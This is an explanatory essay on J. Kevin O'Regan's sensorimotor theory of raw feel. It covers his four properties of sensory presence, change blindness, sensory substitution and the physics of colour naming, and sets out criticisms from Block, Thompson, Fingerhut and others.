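# J. Kevin O'Regan on raw feel: richness, bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness

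## What O'Regan means by raw feel and how he proposes to explain it

J. Kevin O'Regan is an experimental psychologist in Paris, known for his research on vision and for a theory of why sensory experiences feel the way they do. He thinks a sensory experience is a way of interacting with the world, and the brain's role is to make that interaction possible. He calls this the sensorimotor approach. Many scientists who study consciousness look for the brain process that produces the feel of seeing red or hearing a bell, but O'Regan thinks no such process exists.

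O'Regan studied theoretical physics in England before moving to Paris in 1975 to work at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. His theory grew out of a puzzle about vision. The eye picks up fine detail only near the centre of gaze, yet people have the impression of seeing a whole scene sharply at once. In a 1992 paper, O'Regan proposed that the world serves as an outside memory. On this view, viewers need no detailed picture in the head because they can glance at any detail when they want it. In 2001, he and the philosopher Alva Noë extended the idea to perceptual experience in general. Their central idea was the sensorimotor law (they wrote "sensorimotor contingency"), a regular link between what a perceiver does and how the sensory input then changes. According to the review *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025), they named Donald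 MacKay and Gilbert Ryle as their main inspirations. O'Regan set out the theory most fully in his 2011 book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*.

### The explanatory gap

Seeing red may make a driver brake, help a shopper check whether tomatoes are ripe, or remind someone of blood. The raw feel of red is what remains of the experience once we set aside these uses and associations, along with its physical causes. Philosophers also call raw feel "qualia" or, after Thomas Nagel, "what it's like" to have the experience.

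Raw feel is hard for neuroscience to explain. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, imagine a researcher who finds that brain oscillations at 100 Hz reliably accompany seeing red and oscillations at 200 Hz seeing green. Even a perfect correlation would not explain why 100 Hz goes with red and 200 Hz with green rather than the reverse, or why either frequency comes with any feel at all. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this difficulty the explanatory gap in 1983.

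More detail about the brain does not seem to help. In an interview for the Convergent Science Network podcast, recorded just after his book came out, O'Regan supposed that the neurons for red turn out to contain a special neurotransmitter. We would still have to ask why that neurotransmitter gives the feel of red. If the answer were that it has an extra nitrogen atom, we would have to ask the same question about the nitrogen. He concludes that the barrier is logical and that no further measurement will remove it. The philosopher Ned Block, his opponent in a published 2012 debate, thinks we just lack the concepts for now. The 2005 paper compares the problem to writing, where words need letters but nobody would look for a word's meaning in the shapes of its letters.

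### A different question

O'Regan asks what we are doing when we have a feel, instead of what in the brain generates it. His favourite example is the softness of a sponge. To feel that a sponge is soft is to press it and have it give way. In his 2014 chapter *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, he argues that softness in this sense is a law, so it has no location, whether in the sponge, the fingers or the cortex. The law is also abstract, in that it does not matter which fingers press or which muscles contract, and a mechanical gripper could meet the same description.

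Two old puzzles then look much easier, at least for softness. The first is why softness feels the way it does and not like hardness. The answer is that soft things yield and hard things resist. The second is whether a soft sponge could feel hard to someone with unusual neural wiring. O'Regan says this is inconceivable, since what we mean by feeling softness includes the sponge's yielding.

On O'Regan's account, a person can feel something without moving, although the sponge example might suggest otherwise. The 2005 paper illustrates this with the feel of driving a Porsche. O'Regan and his co-authors say this feel is distinguished less by the leather seats or the wind than by how the car handles. It shoots forward when the driver touches the accelerator and swerves when she nudges the wheel, whereas a tractor does neither. If she briefly closes her eyes at speed on the Autobahn and takes her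 hands off the wheel and her foot off the pedal, she is doing nothing and receives very little sensory input. She still has the experience of driving a Porsche, because she still relies on her implicit knowledge of what would happen if she acted. In *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, a summary of a 2010 talk with O'Regan's own comments, Arrabales and O'Regan (2010) add a more everyday example. Someone sitting still in the living room has the feel of being at home because he knows that one way leads to the kitchen and another to the bedroom. However, O'Regan insists in the podcast interview that the perceiver must have moved at some time in the past, because otherwise there would have been no laws to learn.

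O'Regan consistently says that the feeling of softness consists in interacting with a sponge and is not caused by it. When the interviewer spoke of actions and sensations that "give" the feel, he corrected him: "I wouldn't say they give the feel. They constitute the feel." The whole theory depends on this distinction. If the interaction caused the feel, the feel would be a separate thing, and one could ask why this interaction causes that feel, which is the explanatory gap again. That question doesn't arise if the feel consists in the interaction, because there is no second thing to connect. O'Regan still describes his claim as constitutive and not causal in his latest statement of the theory, *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"* (2023).

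Softness is the easiest example for O'Regan because "soft" already means something like "yielding to pressure". Nothing comparable is true of "red" or the smell of onions, which do not seem to involve doing anything. O'Regan admits this and calls extending his account to all sensations a wager, which he makes because the gain would be so large if it succeeded.

### The comparison with life

O'Regan uses the history of biology to show that changing the question is respectable science. At the beginning of the twentieth century, vitalists held that chemistry alone could not account for living things, which must therefore contain a vital spirit. Biologists neither found this spirit nor refuted its existence. Instead, they came to use "life" as a word for organisms that do certain things, such as reproducing and metabolising, and explained each of those activities separately. Whether a virus is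 alive became a matter of definition. O'Regan says the vitalists made what Ryle called a category mistake by treating an abstract description as a substance. He thinks people who look for the neural generator of consciousness are making the same mistake.

In the podcast episode *Kevin O'Regan on consciousness and qualia*, Verschure objected that the theory then risks being true by definition. O'Regan agreed and called it a trick, but one of a kind that is useful in science. In his 2014 chapter, he also acknowledges that the approach is less a theory than a way of thinking. No experiment could therefore refute the basic idea. Its value depends on whether it accounts for what people say about their experiences and suggests research that nobody would otherwise have done.

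The comparison with vitalism has a weakness. Vitalists doubted that chemistry could account for what organisms do, and little of that doubt remained once biologists had explained how organisms do it. But raw feel is defined as what remains of an experience when its uses are set aside, so an account of what perceivers do can seem to change the subject. O'Regan replied in 2014, partly by arguing that people resist because they fear machines will take over the last thing that sets humans apart. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't answer the objection.

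O'Regan has a better reply, which is to ask what is mysterious about raw feel and go through the answers one by one. The abstract of his chapter *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* lists three facts. First, feels differ from one another. Second, the differences have a structure. Red is closer to pink than to green, but no one can say how close it is to the smell of an onion. Third, feels have sensory presence, the quality of seeming real and imposed on us, which thoughts lack. Elsewhere he adds ineffability, the fact that people cannot fully put the quality of an experience into words. He explains presence by measurable properties of our interaction with the world, such as the way moving the body changes sensory input. He explains the other facts by the particular laws of each sense and our limited knowledge of those laws. If these facts are all that people mean by raw feel, then explaining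 them explains raw feel, and a critic has to name something else that is missing.

### Having an experience and being conscious of it

So far the theory concerns the quality of an experience. O'Regan explains separately what makes someone conscious of that quality, and readers who miss this distinction tend to find the theory baffling.

In his 2012 debate with Block, O'Regan describes a driver deep in conversation who stops at a red light without noticing it. O'Regan suggests that in ordinary speech we may say the driver experienced the red light but was not conscious of it. The driver had cognitive access to the redness, meaning that he could use it in his decisions and actions, as he did when he stopped. He lacked a second tier of access, to the fact that he was using the redness. O'Regan defines a conscious sensory experience as one that involves both tiers.

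The 2014 chapter illustrates this with a man washing dishes while absorbed in a television programme. He wipes the plate with the sponge, not the sponge with the plate, so he is using the sponge's softness, but nobody would say he is conscious of it. Nobody would say so of a dishwashing robot that told sponges from plates by their softness either. O'Regan thinks it would still not be enough if the robot printed a line on its screen saying that it was checking for softness, because the dishwashing routine could produce the line automatically. The robot would need to know what it was doing in a wider setting. It would have "in mind", at least potentially, other things it could be attending to instead, such as the noise of the television, the tiredness in its limbs, the unusual number of dishes or the thought that reading a book would be more pleasant. O'Regan calls this higher-order cognitive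 access.

The idea comes from higher-order thought theories, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about being in it. O'Regan thinks these theories are incomplete because a person can be conscious of a fact without feeling it, as when they learn from a book that a sponge is soft. Someone touching the sponge has access to much more than the fact that it is soft. They can tell that they are sensing the softness by touch, through particular fingers, and that a pin hidden in the sponge would grab their attention whether they liked it or not. O'Regan claims that conscious feeling is nothing more than potential access to all such facts.

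### Do frogs and babies feel?

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would drop this second ingredient. They are radical enactivists, who hold that basic forms of mind such as perception are ways of acting in an environment and involve no inner representations. O'Regan reports that they think appealing to cognitive access gives in to the picture of the mind that the sensorimotor approach was meant to replace. Myin himself co-wrote the 2005 paper, and O'Regan credits him with the sponge example.

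O'Regan concedes that access may work without representations, and that higher and lower access may be two ends of a continuum. But he denies that sensorimotor interaction is enough for feeling. Thermostats, missile guidance systems, plants and the immune system all interact with their surroundings in lawful ways, and surely none of them feels anything. Requiring the system to be complex, adaptable or able to learn does not solve the problem, because economies are complex and adaptable too, and it is unclear why those traits should produce feeling. Adding special brain circuits, such as those for emotion or arousal, brings back the explanatory gap, because one then has to explain why those circuits produce feel.

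This rules out the view that any lawful interaction is enough for feel, but it doesn't show that feel requires higher-order access. Many cases fall between a thermostat and a man who knows he is washing up, and O'Regan's own theory can describe one of them. A sudden movement can seize an animal's attention and turn it away from what it was doing, which can't happen to a thermostat because it has no attention. In the podcast interview, O'Regan came close to drawing the line here himself. He said of insects, mice and slugs that where to put the boundary of feeling was a matter of choice, and that it would be "sort of racist" to deny feel to creatures whose interactions have the same properties as ours. About three years later, he rejected any feel that requires only non-cognitive interaction.

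Ordinary usage also supports some of O'Regan's claims and counts against others. He rules out thermostats because nobody would say that they feel, and he brings in higher-order access because that is what people normally mean by "conscious". But people also normally say that a newborn baby feels pain, and many would say the same of a frog. O'Regan departs from this usage and accepts what he calls the uncomfortable conclusion that consciousness comes in degrees, and that creatures with lesser mental capacities do not consciously feel pain as human adults do, "if at all". He adds that consciousness is therefore a poor test for animal rights or for whether to give babies anaesthetics, and that we need other grounds for our ethical practices. His position is consistent, but it revises ordinary usage, which somewhat weakens his appeal to that usage against Hutto and Myin.

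O'Regan's remarks about the driver may contain the more defensible position. If a person can experience a red light without being conscious of it, then perhaps a frog that uses what it sees also has experiences, without knowing it has them. Much of the disagreement would then be about the meaning of "conscious".

### What a robot would need

O'Regan says that if feel is a way of interacting, non-living things could in principle have it. In the 2010 discussion with Arrabales, he said that to be conscious of a sensory feel, a robot must engage in the right kind of interaction and have a notion of self, and that self must have cognitive access to the interaction. He regards the self and its access as computational problems, separate from the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why there is any feel at all. Robots that met these conditions, he said, "should be able to have phenomenal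 consciousness".

He was blunter in the podcast interview. Asked whether the robot of the *Terminator* films would feel pain in a boiling vat, he said yes and added, "You don't have to build anything into a robot for it to feel." Verschure then described a robot hand that squeezes objects and has a program on top to classify them as hard or soft. O'Regan asked only that a needle in the sponge also interrupt whatever the robot was processing. With that addition, he was willing to say that it had feel. His test for the dishwashing robot of 2014 is stricter, since sorting objects correctly and reporting on it no longer count as being conscious of their softness.

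None of these statements is about language models. In the 2023 paper, O'Regan still treats a self as a necessary part of being conscious, but he does not address the question of machines.

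## The four properties that make an experience seem real

Seeing a red patch has a sensory presence that thinking about one lacks. Long before O'Regan, David Hume described this difference in terms of the force and vivacity of perceptions, and Edmund Husserl wrote of objects present "in the flesh". In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) accept these descriptions but ask why perceptions have this quality and thoughts don't. They answer with two physical facts about how perceivers interact with the world. O'Regan later added two more.

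Sensorimotor laws alone do not explain why an experience seems real. In their other 2005 paper, O'Regan and colleagues describe a party game in which a player reaches into an opaque bag and guesses what is inside, perhaps a comb or a potato. At first she feels edges and textures on her fingertips. Then she suddenly feels a whole object, although her fingers still touch only small parts of it. On their account, she feels the whole because she knows how to explore the rest. But memory also gives access to further detail. A man thinking of his grandmother can turn to the colour of her eyes or the smell of her perfume whenever he likes, yet it doesn't seem to him that he is perceiving her. Something besides the availability of further detail must distinguish perceiving from remembering.

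### Richness, bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness

Richness is the abundance of detail that the real world offers the senses, compared with memory or imagination. Someone looking at a bookcase can keep finding titles, creases and dust for as long as she looks. If she shuts her eyes and imagines the bookcase, she soon runs out of details or has to make them up. Richness depends only on how much there is to find, whether or not anything moves or changes. Fingerhut writes in *The Body and the Experience of Presence* that O'Regan, in his 2011 book, counts richness among the things that give seeing its sense of reality.

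Bodiliness is the degree to which moving the body immediately changes sensory input. The slightest twitch of an eye muscle shifts the image on the retina. Turning the head changes the loudness and timing of a sound at each ear. Thoughts have no bodiliness, because moving around does not systematically change them. Nerve signals about heartbeat and digestion have little of it for the same reason, even though they carry sensory information.

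Insubordinateness means that the outside world can change the input without the perceiver doing anything, as when a cloud dims the page she is reading or a friend walks out of sight. Bodiliness, by contrast, concerns changes the perceiver makes herself. An image that someone deliberately calls up has no insubordinateness, because it changes only when she changes it. A tune stuck in the head is a harder case for O'Regan. He thinks insubordinateness matters because it escapes voluntary control, and the tune does too. But the outside world isn't changing the tune, so it doesn't fit his definition.

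Grabbiness is the power of sudden changes in the input to capture attention automatically. A loud bang makes people turn towards it and interrupts whatever they were thinking, planning or saying. The 2005 definition requires this interruption, so a reflex that doesn't interrupt thought does not count. Knowledge lacks grabbiness. If a favourite restaurant closes, nothing alerts its customers until they check.

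A slow change can have insubordinateness without grabbiness. In a 2003 demonstration by Auvray and O'Regan, part of a picture turns from red to blue over ten seconds, and viewers find the change very hard to notice. Their sensory input changes without their doing anything, but the change doesn't grab their attention.

### Seeing a grandmother and remembering her

Suppose the man's grandmother is now sitting in front of him. If he blinks or turns his head, the input from her changes drastically, but his memories of her don't change. If he leans closer, he may find a scar he had never noticed, which his memory could not have supplied. She can also stand up and leave whether he likes it or not.

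O'Regan and colleagues use her glasses to illustrate grabbiness. They imagine that a minor event in the man's brain erases his memory of what her glasses look like. Nothing alerts him, so he discovers the loss only when he next tries to recall them. But if the glasses vanished from her face while he was looking at her, the sudden change would trigger motion detectors early in his visual system. His eyes would jump to the spot and his attention would follow, even if he hadn't been thinking about the glasses.

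They conclude that sensations have a "clinging" quality. We can call up and dismiss thoughts at will, whereas sensations stay with us and draw our attention when something unexpected happens.

### Why the list grew and shrank

The list has changed several times. O'Regan and Noë began with bodiliness and grabbiness, which they emphasised in their 2001 reply to critics, as Bishop and Martin's introduction to *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory* (2014) recounts. Both words appear in the title of a 2004 chapter, O'Regan, Myin and Noë's *Towards an Analytic Phenomenology*. The 2005 papers renamed the two properties "corporality" and "alerting capacity". O'Regan had returned to the older names by his 2010 talk on robots, and the 2011 book added richness and insubordinateness.

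In his published debate with Block, *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), O'Regan lists all four properties in his opening summary and first reply, but omits richness in his later replies. The summary in his 2014 chapter also omits richness. He does not explain the omission in either place.

One reason he might have had is that a plain white wall offers very little detail yet seems no less real than a bookcase, so presence does not seem to need much richness. Fingerhut raises another difficulty, which is that the impression of abundance could come from detailed information that the brain has already taken in but that the person can use only a little at a time. Then richness would not depend on the body, and it would fit poorly in a theory about interaction.

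The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses "richness" differently in his 2014 theory of presence. He thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, including how that input would change if the person moved. An experience has "counterfactual richness" when the brain holds many predictions about such changes, and Seth says this is what makes things seem present. In synaesthesia, someone might see a printed black "A" as red without taking the redness to be really on the page. According to Seth, the redness lacks presence because the brain has few predictions about how it would change with movement. The white wall has little richness in O'Regan's sense but could have a great deal in Seth's, since the brain can predict how the input would change if the viewer stepped back or looked away.

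Seth's idea is therefore closer to bodiliness than to O'Regan's richness. Their main disagreement is that Seth looks for the explanation in a model in the brain, while O'Regan looks for it in the laws of the interaction, which the brain only helps the perceiver to exploit. Seth's approach has more support. Dokic (2024), in *The Feelings of Presence*, says that many analytic philosophers of perception now regard the feeling of presence as a genuine experience with a neural and functional basis in the brain. O'Regan's position is also closer to Seth's than it first appears. The 2005 papers allow that a person who receives no input, as in a dream, can have a sensation if he implicitly assumes that the usual changes would follow his movements, and this assumption looks a lot like a prediction.

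### Objects partly or wholly out of sight

Presence comes in degrees, and *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity* tries to match them to degrees of the two original properties. An object in full view has the most presence. Any movement by the viewer changes the input from it, and if it suddenly moves or changes colour, she will look. An object in the next room has the least. She may be fully conscious that it is there, but her movements don't change any input from it, and it could change completely without alerting her.

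An object partly hidden behind another, or one behind the viewer's back, has an intermediate degree of presence. O'Regan and colleagues say the hidden part keeps some presence because a slight movement would bring it into view. They point out that people often have an almost visual sense of how a shape continues behind the object blocking it. They also cite a 1989 finding by Intraub and Richardson that observers overestimate how much of a partly hidden object they can see.

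The explanation is plausible, but it stretches the definition. Bodiliness was supposed to be the extent to which existing input changes with movement, and the far side of a tomato supplies no visual input. The hidden cases have a different property, which is how small a movement would produce some input. On that measure, the object in the next room should have a little presence too, since the viewer could walk there. Noë accepts this in later work, where, as Fingerhut explains, he holds that even a tomato next door is present in a weak sense to someone who knows how to reach it. Elsewhere, though, he insists that perceptual presence requires input that responds to movement.

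Fingerhut thinks O'Regan ties presence too rigidly to the physical relation between perceiver and object. He says that if someone told you Aristotle was at the door and would knock in a few seconds, Aristotle would become more present to you, although your physical relation to him had not changed. O'Regan could answer that this is a vivid thought and not sensory presence. But he would then need a way to tell the two apart that does not already rely on bodiliness and grabbiness.

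### The phenomenality plot

O'Regan and his co-authors turned these comparisons into a chart, the phenomenality plot, with bodiliness on one axis and grabbiness on the other. The higher a mental state scores on both, the more sensory it should seem. The plot does not measure how conscious a state is, and a thought that scores zero on both can be fully conscious. The two 2005 papers place the main cases roughly as follows.

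| Mental state | Bodiliness | Grabbiness | How sensory it should seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing, touching | High | High | Fully |
| Driving a Porsche | Some | Some | Less than seeing or hearing |
| Being rich | A little | Little or none | Slightly |
| Remembering, thinking | None | None | Not at all |

Driving has only some bodiliness because most movements, such as waving a hand in the air, do nothing to the car. Turning the head changes what the driver sees, but it does so in any car, so that change belongs to the feel of seeing. Being rich involves only a very loose link between movement and input, such as going to a cash machine and getting money. If a rich person's bank gave away all her money by mistake, she wouldn't automatically notice. The plot labels being rich "richness", meaning wealth, not the property of the same name that O'Regan added in 2011.

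The plot in O'Regan's 2011 book still has only two axes, bodiliness and grabbiness. Fingerhut notes that richness and insubordinateness play no important part in it, so adding them to the list did not change how O'Regan graded mental states. States that score much higher on one axis than the other, such as pain and the sense of balance, are harder tests of his account than any state in the table.

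The 2005 papers say that both axes can be measured objectively, for example with an oscilloscope or a voltmeter. Bodiliness would be the amount of change in the sensory input when the body moves, and grabbiness would be the strength of the orienting response to a sudden change. However, the papers place the points by argument, without taking these measurements, which leaves room for inconsistency. One passage of the paper on "corporality" and "alerting capacity" gives the feeling of being rich neither property, while the conclusion gives it intermediate amounts of both.

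Research on robots offers one way to measure something close to bodiliness. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) describes transfer entropy, a quantity from information theory that measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. The researchers used it to measure how strongly a robot's motor commands affected its sensors, and tried to separate the effects of its body, its gait and its surroundings. Transfer entropy would put eyes and ears on the same scale, which a voltmeter would not. But the robot could not report how real anything seemed to it. To test the plot, someone would have to measure both properties in people and compare the results with independent ratings of presence.

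### Change blindness

O'Regan's best-known evidence about grabbiness comes from change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. He argues that people feel they see a whole street at once partly because a sudden change anywhere in it would attract their gaze. If an experimenter could disable the mechanism that draws their gaze, they should fail to notice large changes.

In 1999, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark used "mudsplashes" to hide large changes in pictures. They briefly spattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over a picture, like mud hitting a windscreen, and changed something large at the same moment, such as the white line in the middle of a street. The splashes did not cover the line, but viewers found the change very difficult to see unless they knew about it beforehand, because the splashes set off the same motion detectors as the change and drowned out its signal.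 Researchers have produced the same effect by showing a blank screen between two versions of a picture, and by making the change during a blink, an eye movement or a film cut.

These experiments are good evidence that people rely on sudden signals to notice changes, but much weaker evidence about presence. O'Regan and colleagues write that when something interferes with alerting capacity, "the experience of perception ceases", but the viewers went on seeing the street and missed only the change. The theory should predict this, since viewers still assumed that any sudden change would alert them. A direct test would have to weaken that assumption and measure whether the street then seemed less real. O'Regan told Block that his view of presence had led him to predict change blindness, but the mudsplash study came out two years before he and Noë presented grabbiness in their 2001 reply. The prediction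 could instead have come from his older idea that the world serves as an outside memory.

Some writers drew the stronger conclusion from change blindness that our impression of seeing a detailed world is a "grand illusion". *Beyond the Grand Illusion* lists O'Regan's 1992 paper among the works that proposed this, and argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. Missing a change is puzzling only if seeing means building a detailed picture in the head. If people instead see by exploring a scene over time, they can be right that the detail is there for them to find.

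A related effect limits grabbiness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, also from 1999, people counting the passes in a ball game often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit in the middle of the scene. *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory* distinguishes this from change blindness, because no brief disturbance distracts the viewers and their attention is elsewhere. This makes the result more awkward for O'Regan, since nothing masked the gorilla's arrival and it still did not capture their attention. Grabbiness must therefore depend on what the perceiver is doing as well as on the input, so a voltmeter on the optic nerve could not measure it.

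### Do the properties explain presence or only describe it?

A critic can accept everything so far, including that sensory input changes with movement and captures attention, and still say that O'Regan has only described sensations more carefully. The critic would ask why these properties should make sensory input feel like something.

In 2005, O'Regan and his co-authors called the two properties first steps towards an explanation. They conceded that the properties merely describe sensations for anyone who rejects the sensorimotor approach. But they argued that if one accepts the approach, having a sensation is exercising a skill, so facts about the skill can explain facts about the sensation. They supported this by comparing feel to life. By 2012 O'Regan was more modest, telling Block that the account was "in some sense providing not an explanation, but a definition of feel".

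In an exchange with O'Regan, Block asked why the link between a certain feel and a way of behaving is any less mysterious than the link between that feel and a brain state. O'Regan answered that we describe interactions in much the same language as experiences, so we need no arbitrary rule to link them. He has a point about presence. People say that a pain or a loud noise forces itself on them, and grabbiness is a way in which it literally does. No one would see a similar connection between a 100 Hz oscillation and being forced to attend.

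The reply explains why seeing seems more insistent than remembering. It doesn't explain why either should feel like anything, and Fingerhut, who is otherwise sympathetic to the approach, doubts that it makes any progress on that question. O'Regan can say that being insistent in this way is all that "feeling like something" means. But then the four properties are part of a definition, which needs some other support. The plot could provide that support because it predicts how sensory different states will seem to people, and those predictions, unlike a definition, could be false.

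### Does presence need a living body?

The enactivist philosopher Evan Thompson holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves, as a cell does when it rebuilds its own membrane. In *Sensorimotor Subjectivity*, Thompson (2005) credits O'Regan and Noë with important contributions but argues that their sensorimotor theory also needs an account of the self that perceives and of how that self is aware of its own body. He calls the underlying difficulty the "body-body problem", which is how the body a person experiences from within relates to the living organism that she is.

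Bodiliness requires only that input changes when the body moves, so a security camera on a motorised mount has it. With an alarm that interrupts its other tasks, the camera would also have something like grabbiness. But nothing is at stake for the camera, and it has no sense of itself as the thing that is turning. Scarinzi (2014), in *How enactive is the dynamic sensorimotor account of raw feel?*, similarly objects that O'Regan neglects the subjectivity of experience, and calls his approach only "semi-enactive".

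O'Regan would agree that the camera feels nothing, but his reason would be that it lacks a self with cognitive access to what it is doing. Degenaar and O'Regan reply to the enactivists more directly in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism* (2015). They distinguish their view, which stresses perceptual capacities, from the view that experience is essentially connected with self-maintenance or with capacities that accompany it. They then argue that sensorimotor enactivism can accommodate self-maintenance, autonomous action and emotion.

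Plants are a problem for Thompson's view. They maintain themselves as animals do, and O'Regan takes it as obvious that they feel nothing, so self-maintenance can't be enough for experience. It might still be necessary, and on that point the two views do conflict, because O'Regan thinks a robot that was not alive could feel.

Thompson's demand for bodily awareness is harder for O'Regan to meet, because O'Regan brings in the self only to explain how a person becomes conscious of an experience. For Thompson, a sense of one's own body is already part of perceiving. Fingerhut takes a narrower lesson from the enactivists, agreeing that presence depends on our engagement with the world but arguing that it must also depend on how much things matter to us. A snarling dog seems more present than a parked car, even when both are still and in full view.

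## Why the senses differ and why their qualities cannot be described

O'Regan uses the four properties to explain why an experience has a sensory feel at all, but they cannot explain which feel it has. A red patch and a green one both vanish when the viewer blinks, and either would catch her eye if it suddenly moved, yet they look different. O'Regan explains such differences with more specific sensorimotor laws. Some apply to a whole sense and distinguish seeing from hearing, while others apply only to a single quality such as red.

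### How seeing differs from hearing

O'Regan and colleagues think seeing and hearing feel different because their input responds differently when the perceiver acts. They compare four actions in their other 2005 paper. They object that explaining the difference by the parts of the brain involved leaves the explanatory gap open. They regard appeals to visual and auditory cortex as today's version of an idea from the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller, who proposed that each sensory nerve has a "specific nerve energy" that gives its sensations their character.

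| Action | What happens to input from the eyes | What happens to input from the ears |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | It changes greatly | Nothing |
| Moving the eyes | The image slides across the retina | Nothing |
| Turning the head | The image shifts | Timing and loudness change between the two ears |
| Walking forward | The image expands | The sound gets louder in both ears |

On their account, seeing and hearing each consist in exploring the world under a different set of laws, so these patterns do more than indicate which sense is at work. As with driving a Porsche, the perceiver need not be doing any of these things at the time.

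In his debate with O'Regan, Block asked which laws are supposed to matter for conscious experience. He cited an experiment by Goodale and Murphy (1997) in which people reached for rectangular blocks at positions between 5 and 70 degrees from their line of sight. They shaped their grip about equally well at every position, although conscious discrimination is roughly ten times worse at 70 degrees than at 5. Some laws of vision therefore guide the hand without seeming to affect how things look. Block doubted that anyone could pick out the relevant laws without already relying on what the conscious experience is like.

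O'Regan answered that nobody needs to pick which laws count, because every law that makes a difference to behaviour belongs to the quality. On this view, being able to reach accurately for a blurry object, or step over a kerb without looking down, is part of what peripheral vision is like. This is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a law that changes behaviour without changing what people report about their experience no longer counts against it.

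### Seeing with the skin or the ears

If the quality of seeing comes from the laws of seeing, it shouldn't matter which nerves carry the input. O'Regan and colleagues therefore predict that touch or sound could feel like vision if the input obeyed vision's laws and the brain had the computing power to extract them.

In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that comes close to testing this. A video camera controlled a grid of vibrators on a blind person's skin, turning a pattern of light into a pattern of touch. Users who moved the camera themselves learned to recognise objects and came to perceive those objects as in front of them, not on their skin. Later devices put a 12-by-12 pattern on the tongue or turned the camera's image into sound.

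Pat Fletcher, who used a sound-based device, said at a 2002 conference that she saw through it. But she had lost her sight as an adult, so the sounds may have called up the kind of visual images she had learned to form when she could see. People blind from birth have no such images, but they can't say whether the experience resembles seeing. Blindfolded sighted people can. When Auvray, Hanneton and O'Regan trained a few of them on a sound-based device in 2007, some likened the experience to seeing and others to hearing or to a new sense, and their answers varied with the task. Deroy and Auvray argued in 2012 that using such devices is more like reading, where a practised reader goes straight to the meaning but still sees the print.

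The devices clearly let people perceive objects at a distance through an unusual channel, but it is much less clear whether the experience becomes visual. O'Regan and colleagues can reply that no device reproduces all of vision's laws. A 12-by-12 grid, for example, has only 144 points, and closing the eyes does not affect it. They expect the experience to be visual only to the degree that the laws match, and they noted in 2005 that nobody had systematically analysed which laws the devices reproduce. Without that analysis, defenders of the theory can attribute any report of non-visual experience to a poor match.

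They also cite Mriganka Sur's group, who rerouted fibres from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex and found that the animals could see with it. This is good evidence that a region's place in the brain does not determine which sense it serves, although it can't show what the ferrets' experience was like.

The rubber hand illusion is weaker support. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one in time with each other, and after about ten minutes she feels the touch on the rubber hand. But she doesn't move, so the illusion depends on a match between sight and touch rather than on a law linking her actions to her sensory input. O'Regan and colleagues predicted that her own movements would strengthen the illusion, but no one had tested this yet.

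### Red as a law about light

Differences within a sense are harder to explain, because there is nothing obvious one can do with a red thing but not with a green one.

According to O'Regan and colleagues, to see red is to know implicitly that certain patterns of change currently apply. When someone tilts a sheet of red paper, for example, it reflects more bluish light from the sky, more yellowish sunlight or more reddish lamplight. Eye movements also change the signal. The light-sensitive cells called cones differ in density and mixture between the centre of the eye and its edges, so when the viewer's gaze moves off a red patch, the signal from the patch changes in a way that is typical of red.

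If so, changing the pattern should eventually change the colour. In work published in 1951, Ivo Kohler had people wear goggles that tinted one side of the visual field yellow, for example, and the other blue. At first, the same object looked yellowish or bluish depending on where they pointed their eyes, but within days colours looked normal again. Fatigue in the cones can't easily explain this, because the centre of the retina received both tints in turn. The visual system apparently adjusted for the direction of gaze. Other researchers criticised Kohler's experiments, but O'Regan and colleagues report that Aline Bompas and O'Regan confirmed this kind of adaptation using half-tinted spectacles.

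O'Regan and colleagues also describe an experiment that uses an eye tracker to turn a red patch green whenever the viewer looks away from it. They predict that viewers will come to see the patch as the same colour whether they look directly at it or see it at the edge of their vision. In 2005 they reported "some degree of success" in testing this and other predictions about colour.

Adaptation shows that the link between eye movements and visual input can influence how colours look, but not that a colour consists in that link. Someone who thinks the brain generates colour experience would also expect the brain to correct for a tint that comes and goes with eye movements, much as it corrects for the difference between daylight and lamplight.

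### The mathematics of red

People think of red and blue as elementary colours but of yellowish green as a mixture. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, argued that something in the physics of light and surfaces singles out particular colours. Most researchers assume that nothing in the physics does this and attribute the distinction to the way the brain codes colour. Others share that assumption but attribute the distinction to culture or language.

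Human eyes have three types of cone, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. The eye therefore registers any light as three numbers. Let *u* stand for the three numbers that the light falling on a surface would produce, and *v* for the three produced by the light the surface reflects. Both change as the surface moves from sun to shade. Philipona and O'Regan looked for a fixed rule for each surface that would give *v* from *u*.

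Such a rule isn't guaranteed to exist, because two lights can produce the same three numbers but contain different wavelengths, which the surface may reflect differently. But daylight is close to a mixture of three basic spectra in varying amounts. If *c* stands for the three amounts, then *u* = *Uc* and *v* = *Vc*, where *U* and *V* are three-by-three matrices and *V* depends on the surface. If *U* has an inverse, then *v* = *Au*, where the single matrix *A* = *VU*⁻¹ describes what the surface does to light. *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities* (Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan, 2015) reports that in the original study this rule left at most about 1.5% of the variation in the reflected signal unexplained.

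For most surfaces, the reflected signal varies in three dimensions as the light changes. If the matrix describing a surface is singular, the signal varies only within a plane or along a line. The variation for yellow surfaces is close to a plane, partly because they absorb most short-wavelength light, so the response of the short-wavelength cones hardly varies. For vivid red, green and blue surfaces, the variation is close to a line.

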